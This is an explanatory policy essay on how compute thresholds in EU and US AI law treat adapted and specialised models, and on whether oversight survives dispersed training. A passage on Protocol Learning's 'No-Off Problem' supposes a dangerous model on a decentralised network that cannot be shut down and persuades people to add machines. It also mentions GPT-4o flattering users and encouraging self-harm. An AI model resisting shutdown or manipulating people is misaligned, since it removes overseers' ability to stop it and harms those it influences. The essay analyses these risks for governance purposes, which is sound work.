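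Running a private model also means keeping a chip switched on. An idle H100 draws perhaps 100 watts, or nearly 0.9 MWh a year before counting the rest of the server. Using a small model to answer the fifty lawyers' questions would save about 0.7 MWh a year, so the firm could use more electricity with its own small model than with a large shared one. Several firms could share a server to keep it busy, but they would depend on whoever runs it.

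## How compute thresholds in law count specialised models

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI developers have special duties. A compute threshold is easy to apply when one company trains a general model from scratch, but harder to apply to a specialised model like the Portuguese legal one, whose developers did 0.3% of the computation. Alibaba did the rest when it trained the base model. Such a model can be far below a threshold or far above it, depending on whether the law counts the base model's compute.

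### Why lawmakers use compute

Lawmakers mostly care about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, give four reasons for using compute instead:

- Scaling laws link it to ability.
- Developers can estimate it before they start training.
- Outsiders, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can check it without seeing trade secrets.
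- It costs money, so the duties fall on developers who can afford them.

At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about $140 million. A law firm that spends $7,200 adapting a model uses far less compute than either.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a threshold as a trigger that identifies models worth examining further, which regulators can do through reports and evaluations. Supporters of thresholds don't claim that compute measures how dangerous a model is.

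### The European Union's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers. The developer can contest this classification by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the threshold.

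The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest counting a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The Act gives no compute figure for this, and the guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Developers of general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers can skip most of the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

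The Commission based the 10²³ FLOP threshold on eight models with roughly a billion parameters, which took between 7.5×10²² and 6.5×10²³ FLOP to train. One of them has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so it exceeds the threshold at 1.3×10²³ FLOP. A model with 28 billion parameters, trained on the recommended 20 tokens per parameter (560 billion in total), would take 9.4×10²² FLOP and fall just below the threshold, although it would probably be much more capable than the 600-million-parameter model.

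Under the Commission's guidelines, a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP still counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks well, and a model trained with more doesn't count if it can do only a few. The Commission's examples of narrow models, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, include models for transcribing speech, sharpening images, playing chess and modelling the weather.

The guidelines give no example of a model built for a profession. Their test is what the model can do, so training on a single subject would not be enough for an exemption. A legal model that drafts letters, summarises documents and answers questions would be hard to present as narrow. BloombergGPT, trained with 1.7×10²³ FLOP, would probably count as general-purpose even though half its training text was financial. ESM3 and Evo 2 each used more than 10²⁴ FLOP but probably wouldn't count, because they work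 with biological sequences rather than language.

### The one-third rule for adapted models

Under the guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for this is:

C_modification > C_base / 3

If the firm trains the same number of parameters as the original developer did, 6N appears on both sides of the formula and cancels out:

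D_modification > D_base / 3

For continued pretraining, the rule therefore depends on the amount of text. A firm crosses the threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the base model did. The full legal run on Qwen2.5 used 58.7 billion tokens, compared with 18 trillion for the base, so it reached about a hundredth of the threshold. Few domains have enough text to come close, but programming does. Qwen2.5-Coder trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, or 31% of the base's total. The rule didn't apply because Qwen was modifying its own model, but an outside firm that did the same would have stayed just below the threshold.

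The limit is relative because training a larger model on the same text takes more compute. A fixed limit would let a firm change a small model more than a large one.

If a firm doesn't know how much compute its base model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold: 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP if the base model poses systemic risk and 3.3×10²² if it doesn't. Strangely, this lets a firm do a hundred times more training on the riskier kind of model before it takes on any duties. The lower figure can also be much stricter than the ordinary rule. For Qwen2.5's 14B model, the ordinary limit would be a third of its training compute, or 5.3×10²³ FLOP, which is 16 times higher.

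A firm that exceeds the threshold when modifying a model without systemic risk has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model poses systemic risk, the firm takes on all the duties for such models. The Commission admits that few modifications may meet the threshold at present and calls it forward-looking.

### What goes into the European total

For the 10²⁵ threshold, the guidelines count nearly all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. They treat some common ways of making a specialised model very differently.

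| Activity | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Training a base model whose parameters the new model starts from | Yes |
| Training specialists whose parameters go into a merged model | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic text, including text that the developer throws away | Yes |
| Generating synthetic text that anyone can download | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |

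A group of hospitals that merged their specialised models would have to add up the compute each hospital used. Under the guidelines, the group's coordinator is usually responsible, though sometimes the group itself is. Covenant-72B, which strangers trained together over the internet, took about 4.8×10²³ FLOP, well above the general-purpose threshold.

For models not classed as posing systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that "directly" contributes to changing the parameters. This leaves some doubt about how to count reinforcement learning, where much of the compute goes to generating attempts rather than updating the model.

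### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left its compute thresholds unchanged. The amending regulation's list of changes skips Articles 51 to 55, which contain the rules on systemic risk and on developers' duties. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) that the duties for general-purpose models continue without delay. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who ignore these duties.

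One amendment gives the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. A specialist firm that crossed the one-third threshold and built a product on the resulting model might therefore come under a new supervisor, in addition to having new paperwork. Exceptions include systems for the administration of justice.

The European Commission's later *General FAQ* keeps the one-third rule and adds that firms become responsible for a modified model only in exceptional circumstances. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports on a separate question-and-answer document, in which the AI Office says it has mostly relied on technical talks with companies and will use its formal powers when those talks fail.

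### American laws and a proposed treaty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The model must also be trained on broad data, produce general outputs and have a wide range of possible uses, so a protein or weather model would fall outside the law at any size.

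Most of the duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. This would spare nearly all small specialists. The law is less clear about a large company that fine-tunes an open model whose training had already taken more than 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a frontier developer as one that "trained or initiated the training" of such a model. A company that did only the last 0.1% of the training could argue that this doesn't describe it, but the law also counts later fine-tuning towards the total, which suggests that it does. California has no equivalent of the one-third rule to decide such cases.

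New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The legislature tried to account for inherited ability in the version it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments, including the $500 million revenue threshold, that brought it close to California's law.

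President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) notes that he provided no meaningful replacement.

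In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10²² FLOP. Further training of an existing model would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. Law firms could keep adapting existing open models, since their runs take around 10²¹ FLOP. But the consortium that might replace Alibaba by training its own 14-billion-parameter base model would need 1.6×10²⁴ FLOP, which the treaty would forbid.

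### Thomson as a worked example

The final run for the large Thomson model lasted about three weeks, on at most 368 B200 chips. The guidelines let a developer estimate compute from the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation. A B200 can do about 2.25×10¹⁵ operations a second, and 30% is a plausible utilisation:

368 × 1.81×10⁶ seconds × 2.25×10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 4.5×10²³ FLOP

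This estimate is deliberately high. The final run took 87,800 chip-hours, less than half of what 368 chips could provide in three weeks, so the same method gives 2.1×10²³ for that run.

The base, Qwen3.5, uses 17 billion parameters on each token. Its compute depends on how much text it trained on, and a reasonable assumption is 36 trillion tokens, the amount used for two of the small models in the Commission's annex:

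6 × 1.7×10¹⁰ × 3.6×10¹³ ≈ 3.7×10²⁴ FLOP

The model has 397 billion parameters in total, but the formula in the guidelines is only for models that use all their parameters on every token. Using the total by mistake would give 8.6×10²⁵, far above the threshold for systemic risk.

| Rule | What it counts | Thomson (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU one-third rule | Adaptation | 4.5×10²³ | 1.2×10²⁴ | Below |
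| EU substitute, if the base's compute is unknown and it poses no systemic risk | Adaptation | 4.5×10²³ | 3.3×10²² | 14 times above |
| EU systemic risk | Base and adaptation | 4.1×10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | Below |
| California and New York | Base and adaptation | 4.1×10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | Below |
| Order 14110 (revoked) | Base and adaptation | 4.1×10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | Below |
| Proposed treaty, further training | Adaptation | 4.5×10²³ | 10²³ | 4.5 times above |

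The result under the one-third rule doesn't depend much on the assumed amount of text used to train the base model. The adaptation would exceed the one-third threshold only if the base model had been trained on fewer than about 13 trillion tokens, and Qwen2.5, an earlier generation, was already trained on 18 trillion.

If Thomson Reuters could not estimate the base model's compute, the substitute threshold of 3.3×10²² would apply, and whether the company had any duties would depend on how compute was counted. For continued pretraining alone, the company's own figure of 2.5×10²³ is well above the threshold, while 6ND gives 2×10²², which is below it. The two estimates differ by a factor of twelve, although the guidelines ask for estimates accurate to within 30%. Open-weight developers could remove the problem by publishing how much compute they used.

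Leaving out experiments also affects the compute count. If all 368 chips had run for the full three months of development, they would have done about 1.9×10²⁴ FLOP, well over a third of the base model's compute. Most of that would have gone on trials that the guidelines exclude.

### Inherited ability

The best argument for the one-third rule is that it keeps small adaptations from inheriting the base model's compute total. Qwen2.5's 14B model used 16 times the general-purpose threshold in training compute. If every adaptation inherited that total, a firm that spent $1,500 training the model for legal work would have the same duties as Alibaba, and so would thousands of others. Regulators would learn very little from their documentation, since the base model's developer already has to provide it. The Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* calls the thresholds for modified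 models relatively high, but the duties manageable for those who cross them.

The rule's weakness is that very little compute can change a model's behaviour a great deal. The first stage of Thomson's training took about 5×10²⁰ FLOP at 30% utilisation, or around 1/2,400 of the one-third limit. Yet it made the model easier to misuse, and another firm might have stopped training there. A regulator could still act, because the Commission's underlying test refers to a significant change in systemic risk, but a firm that looked only at the compute figure would conclude it had nothing to report.

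The two European thresholds also leave a gap. Suppose a base model took 9×10²⁴ FLOP to train and an outside firm adds 2.5×10²⁴. The total of 1.15×10²⁵ is above the systemic-risk threshold, but the firm added only 28% of the base model's compute, so it isn't responsible for the new model under the one-third indicator. Repeated training raises a similar problem. Chen and colleagues hope to start each new Thomson from the last, and three rounds of 4.5×10²³ would exceed a third of the original base model's compute, but the guidelines give no rule for adding up rounds.

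Distillation avoids the count more completely. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Under the European guidelines, the teacher's training would not count towards the student's total. Including it would be difficult, because one teacher may have thousands of students, and a developer who trains on text from the web may not know which models wrote it. New York's original clause was a reasonable compromise, since it covered only expensive distillation from the largest models.

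### Narrow models that could be dangerous

A specialised model that helps design proteins or genomes could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin, and it can lead its field with a fraction of the compute of a frontier chatbot. Order 14110 set a lower threshold for biological models to address this. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found one model well above that threshold, a Chinese protein model called xTrimoPGLM-100B that took about 6×10²³ operations to train, and more than a dozen within a factor of ten of it.

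The word "primarily" left a loophole for general models. Epoch AI points out that a general model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP might use around ten trillion tokens, enough to include all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences. At ESM3's average of about 280 tokens per protein, these sequences would make up about 2 trillion tokens, a fifth of the total. The model would have been trained on more than twice as many protein sequences as ESMC, but the lower threshold would not have applied because most of its training data would have been something other than protein sequences.

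With the order gone, none of the compute thresholds now in force is likely to cover a pure protein or DNA model. The European indicator requires language or images, and California's law requires general abilities. The EU does regulate some specialised systems by their use, whatever their compute. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists employment, education, essential services and the administration of justice among the high-risk areas. The duties for these areas now start in December 2027. A system that helps judges would fall under those rules, but they don't list protein design as high-risk.

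Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* argues that regulators who concentrate on models above a compute threshold may neglect others that are just as risky, and that developers may try to get around the threshold instead of reducing the risks. Cohere develops models and has an interest in lighter rules, but biological models support its first point. AlphaFold 2 took about 3×10²¹ FLOP, a thirtieth of the revoked threshold. A biological model's training data can also matter more than how long it trains. The Evo 2 team made its model safer by leaving certain viruses out of the training data, which hardly changed the compute.

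Training a biological model with 10²³ FLOP costs about $140,000 in rented compute, so a reporting rule at that level would affect few laboratories and cost each of them little. The rule would miss dangerous models trained with less compute, and regulators would need a second rule, perhaps based on training data, to catch those.

### Falling compute for the same ability

Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calls the reduction massive and lists 36 improvements in pretraining that went into just two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is:

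C(t) = C(0) / gᵗ

Suppose g is 3, so that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. An ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 3.3×10²⁴ next year and about 1.2×10²³ in four years, which is close to the threshold the EU now uses for any general-purpose model. By then, a threshold fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP would no longer cover some models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

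Anthropic says that most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which puts them below California's threshold. The company may still have duties under the state's law if any of its other models exceeds the threshold.

Developers keep spending more on compute, so the number of models above any fixed threshold grows. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues think a threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would mean raising the current one. They also warn that the link between pretraining compute and ability has weakened, because developers now get more from synthetic data and letting models reason for longer before they answer.

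Whether to raise or lower a threshold therefore depends on its purpose. A regulator monitoring frontier models, whose abilities nobody yet knows, should raise it as the largest training runs grow. A regulator worried about a particular ability, such as helping to build a weapon, would have to lower it every year. The law allows either, since the European Commission can adjust the EU threshold and California's Department of Technology must review its definitions annually.

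Raising the thresholds would not impose new obligations on specialised developers, but lowering them would eventually impose obligations on the people that cheaper training is supposed to help. If the EU cut its systemic-risk threshold to a third of its level each year, the first cut would bring in a model like the Swiss consortium's Apertus, which took 6.7×10²⁴ FLOP to train. After four years, the threshold would cover training runs that cost about $170,000, which a university or a mid-sized company could afford.

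## What oversight can rest on if training disperses

A compute threshold works only if regulators can find the developers who cross it. At present they mostly can, because of four properties of computing hardware that *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) takes from earlier work by Sastry and colleagues:

- Outsiders can detect it, since the largest training sites need enormous buildings and power connections.
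- Suppliers can withhold it by refusing to sell or rent chips to a particular customer.
- Inspectors can measure it by counting chips and hours.
- Only a few companies make the chips, so governments have few suppliers to supervise.

Tracking chips and electricity also gives governments some warning of more capable models, as Caputo (2025) points out.

### What each kind of dispersal weakens

Separate development makes training hard to detect, measure or prevent by withholding chips. A law firm adapting Qwen2.5's 14-billion-parameter model needs only eight chips, which it can get almost anywhere, and draws about 10 kilowatts for a few days or weeks. The firm can estimate its own compute, but nobody else has much reason to check. Even the base model's training would hardly stand out. At the eight-H100 server's speed, Alibaba could have done it in a hundred days with about 60 servers drawing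 a total of 600 kilowatts. Power use is therefore of little help in identifying training runs below the frontier. However, separate development doesn't change the fact that the strongest base models come from a few companies.

A decentralised run can use a lot of computing power in total but little at any one site. Each server in the Covenant-72B run probably drew about 15 kilowatts, and the companies that sold the chips had no way of knowing that the buyers would later pool them. But a network that recruits strangers has to advertise, so regulators may find it more easily online than by looking for the buildings that house its servers. Such a network also needs at least as many chips as a data centre would for the same result, so it still matters for oversight that few companies make them.

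### Distributed and decentralised runs pose different risks

Kryś and colleagues classify training runs by how many parties contribute machines and how many places the machines are in:

| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Grok 3 | GPT-4.5 |
| Many parties | No known example | INTELLECT-1 |

A distributed run such as GPT-4.5's still has an owner whom a government can question, fine or order to stop. In their view, the main risk of such a run is that it makes the largest companies more dominant.

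Decentralised runs raise the risk that powerful models spread to many more people. Kryś and colleagues think this would matter most if today's open-weight developers stopped releasing their models. Reinforcement learning makes it easier to take part in a run. For example, a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can generate attempts at tasks with the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1.

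Decentralised runs could also be hard to shut down. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but serving it to millions of people takes a cluster, and a government can find the cluster's owner. A true peer-to-peer network would have no such owner. Its machines would coordinate directly with each other, accept new members without anyone's approval and carry on when some of them left. Existing networks, however, have a server that synchronises the model, an organisation that assigns the work, or both. Covenant's participants, for example, exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage service, so a government could have disrupted the run by going to one company.

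Both kinds of run make it easier to divide one training run among several cloud providers so that no single job looks large, a practice called "compute structuring". This makes a breach of the European rules harder to discover, although the developer's legal duties stay the same because the rules count the whole run. Providers might detect structuring if they shared information about their customers' network traffic, but Kryś and colleagues say that work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly. Kryś and colleagues are also uncertain how likely anyone is to try structuring.

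They don't take a position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences against misuse improve.

### How serious the threat is now

In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say fears about dispersed training are overstated. The article gives several reasons. Only around a dozen companies own enough data centres for frontier training, even across many sites. Cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of compute. Anyone who built many secret sites would also have to lay a lot of fibre between them, which is hard to hide.

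These are good arguments about distributed runs, but they apply less to volunteers who already have chips and internet connections. For volunteers, the article relies on Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil, who says the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training. Covenant-72B has since weakened that argument, although the shortage of chips remains. The article also warns that a shift to reinforcement learning could make dispersed training more practical.

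Epoch AI points out that even if decentralised networks stay well behind the frontier, they limit what regulation can achieve if it is enforced through large data centres. A government can't rely on inspecting those data centres to enforce a ban on a certain kind of model if a network of small sites could train the same model. So far, such networks can train models up to about the size of Covenant-72B. A network with Folding@home's peak speed could exceed the European threshold for systemic risk in a hundred days.

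*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic and warns that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs within a decade. It also cites Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it as a general capability would mean controlling all such computing, which is unrealistic. This is a strong objection to supervising every training run, but a rule for the few largest runs needs much less control. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that regulators should design rules with dispersed training in mind.

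### The argument that shared training is safer

Some people building decentralised networks think these networks would reduce the risks of AI. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) of Pluralis Research proposes a system in which participants earn part-ownership of a model by contributing compute.

The network would split the model's parameters among its members and never let anyone collect a full copy for less than the cost of training a new one. Otherwise, somebody could copy the finished model, run it more cheaply in a data centre and leave the contributors with nothing. Long argues that this system, which he calls Protocol Learning, would lower risk in four ways:

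- **Power.** If most schools used AI tutors from two or three companies, those companies would influence how a generation sees the world. Shared ownership would spread that influence, and contributors would have less reason to race each other.
- **Geopolitics.** Smaller countries could contribute compute and get a say in a model they could never afford to train alone.
- **Transparency.** The training data and methods would be public, so users could look for behaviour that somebody had planted.
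- **Misuse.** Nobody could remove the safeguards privately, because changes to the model would need the network's agreement.

The protection against misuse depends on keeping the model impossible to copy, and Long leaves the technical details to later work. But Covenant-72B's participants held full copies of the model, and its developers released the parameters. Public training data would help researchers, but it wouldn't reveal everything a model had learned from it. The argument about racing also depends on networks becoming larger than any company. Long points out that Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, some 70 times what Meta's planned purchase of 350,000 H100s would draw. Covenant's network, however, averaged about 135 AI chips.

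Long concedes that no single party could halt such a model, and considers this "No-Off Problem" the most serious long-term risk of the proposal. The owner of a data centre can cut its power, but a model on a decentralised network keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold all its parts. Nearly all contributors would have to leave at about the same time to stop it. A valuable model would earn them money, which would encourage them to stay and attract others to replace those who left. A dangerous model that was good at influencing people might also persuade them to add machines.

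Outsiders might stop a training run by joining it and deliberately contributing bad updates. This works only if the network checks just a sample of the work. Better checks would protect the network from cheats but also block this sabotage, and Long says the only option left might then be to physically disrupt the communication infrastructure. The design therefore gives up a simple way to stop the model in order to make private misuse harder.

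### Competition, privacy and national control

The other arguments for dispersing AI don't need a peer-to-peer network. By 3 August 2026, more than 270 organisations had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter opposing a ban on open-weight models. It argues that such models let hospitals, factories and small businesses use cheap specialised models for everyday work, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that would benefit from cheap models, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. The letter also acknowledges that developers can't control a model after releasing it and that modified versions are hard to trace.

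Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies have warned policymakers about powerful open models. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say tighter scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies from competitors. OpenAI signed the letter two days after the article appeared. Anthropic isn't listed as a signatory, but in a statement that July it denied ever advocating a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good.

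The privacy argument for dispersed training is that it could use data that owners won't hand over. Kryś and colleagues mention private conversations, records from cars and security-camera footage. Owners could train on this data where it is, which would also help countries that don't allow such data to cross their borders. Owners would still need to limit what the shared parameters reveal about the data, as the tests of FlexOlmo showed.

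National control may be the strongest reason for separate development. Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build frontier models and will instead adapt open ones to local languages and laws. An incident in June 2026 shows the danger of relying on a company abroad. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide. A hospital running an adapted open model on its own server would have kept its access.

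### Where governments could still intervene

Governments have other ways to control AI, but many of them don't reach someone who adapts an open model on one server. The table compares that case with a decentralised training run.

| Point of control | Someone adapting an open model on one server | A decentralised run |
|---|---|---|
| Release of open base models | Only by limiting which future models they can start from | Only if the run starts from an open model |
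| Chip supply | No | Yes, by limiting its size |
| Cloud providers' knowledge of customers | Only if they rent the server, and then weakly | Only participants who rent |
| Duties on large developers | No | Probably not, if no participant is large |
| Tests of ability | Only if the tester knows about the model and can get it | Yes, if the network lets testers use the model |
| Rules at the point of use | Yes, for regulated uses | Yes, for regulated uses |

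*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains why governments hesitate to regulate adapters directly. There are many adapters, ranging from individuals to large corporations, and rules that suit one may be pointless for another. An adapter may also know too little about the base model to identify the risks. Williams and colleagues expect that governments will have to make base-model developers reduce the risks of later changes. They favour direct duties only for adapters who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

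Developers have the most influence over an open base model before they release it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews what they can do at that stage. Removing a whole scientific field from the training data seems to give more lasting protection than training the model to refuse requests. Someone adapting the model would then have to teach it the missing field, which takes data and compute, whereas removing a model's refusals sometimes takes only minutes, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). In one study, the filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, though it also removed many harmless documents. One attempt at filtering with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss was ineffective.

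Casper and colleagues also suggest giving people limited access first, so that the developer can notice problems before publishing the parameters. A developer can't recall parameters it has published. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, it went back to the earlier version. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. New rules would not affect a law firm that already has a copy of Qwen2.5.

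American rules would also miss much of the supply of capable open-weight models, because most of them are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. In August 2026, the Trump administration was setting up a voluntary review of advanced models before release, lasting up to 30 days according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the review excluded open models, but Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies they might add them. MacCarthy thinks officials should include open models. He argues that a ban on models that failed the review could still apply to American cloud companies and download sites such as Hugging Face, even if it couldn't reach servers abroad. The ban would make a dangerous model harder to get but would do little about existing copies.

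**Chip supply.** Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. Training an adapter on one server takes about one two-millionth of that, and older chips will do. No plausible limit on sales would prevent this without also stopping most other computing. Supply limits do affect anyone who wants to train a strong base model, whether in one building or over a network, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful. They suggest paying more attention to memory speed and to the equipment that connects chips within a server. Anthropic wants tighter controls on sales to China but notes that distillation from American models partly makes up for a shortage of chips.

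Cloud providers know who is paying and how hard the chips are working, which helps identify customers who rent thousands of them. But someone adapting an existing model on one server rented for four days looks like any other small customer. If providers had to report every customer who used 10²³ FLOP, that person could rent the server for a year before being reported. A much lower threshold would bring in universities, start-ups and companies doing ordinary work, and would still miss firms that own their servers.

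Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating companies by their spending instead of models by their compute. Their sample law places special duties on developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. Thomson Reuters' whole $40 million project would fall far below this threshold, as would a firm with one server.

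Ball and Ramakrishnan designed the rule to spare small developers. It also avoids disputes over how to count compute, and it can cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as poor protection of secret algorithms. But if a decentralised network had a thousand contributors who each spent $2 million a year, they would together spend $2 billion, twice the limit, without any single organisation exceeding it.

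Three US states have laws on frontier safety plans, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that nearly all the frontier rules it examined require security measures, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft. Protecting parameters from theft is pointless once a developer has published them, so assessment before release matters more for open models.

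**Tests of ability.** Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says China would have to take part for this to work. For open models, Casper and colleagues recommend testing both the published version and versions that testers have tampered with, for example by fine-tuning them for a harmful task. One such test could reveal risks that would otherwise appear in thousands of separate adaptations, but it wouldn't predict what abilities a specialist could add with years of private laboratory data.

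The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes judging test results by marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the danger from models and other technology that people already have. By that standard, another adapted contract-drafting model hardly needs a test, while a new model for designing proteins might. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that making legal duties depend on test results would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities.

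The **point of use** is the only point of control in the table that reliably covers an ordinary firm with one server, because the firm's business is visible even when its training isn't. The EU's high-risk rules, once they apply, will cover an employer that uses a specialised model to choose job applicants. European data-protection law already applies to personal data used in fine-tuning, as Williams and colleagues note.

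Rules on use can be more burdensome than they seem. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required assessments of AI systems that affect access to jobs, banking and other services. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write one, because the site's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. Such rules also do little about a person who secretly adapts a model to cause harm, because police can investigate only after the person has acted or given them reason for suspicion.

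Governments could also clarify who has to pay when an adapted model causes harm, which Williams and colleagues list as an alternative to new regulation. A firm would then have a reason to properly test its model for legal work without having to register it or report its compute. But the injured person would have to show who was at fault, which could be hard because, as Casper and colleagues point out, open models often pass through several developers in different countries before anyone uses them.
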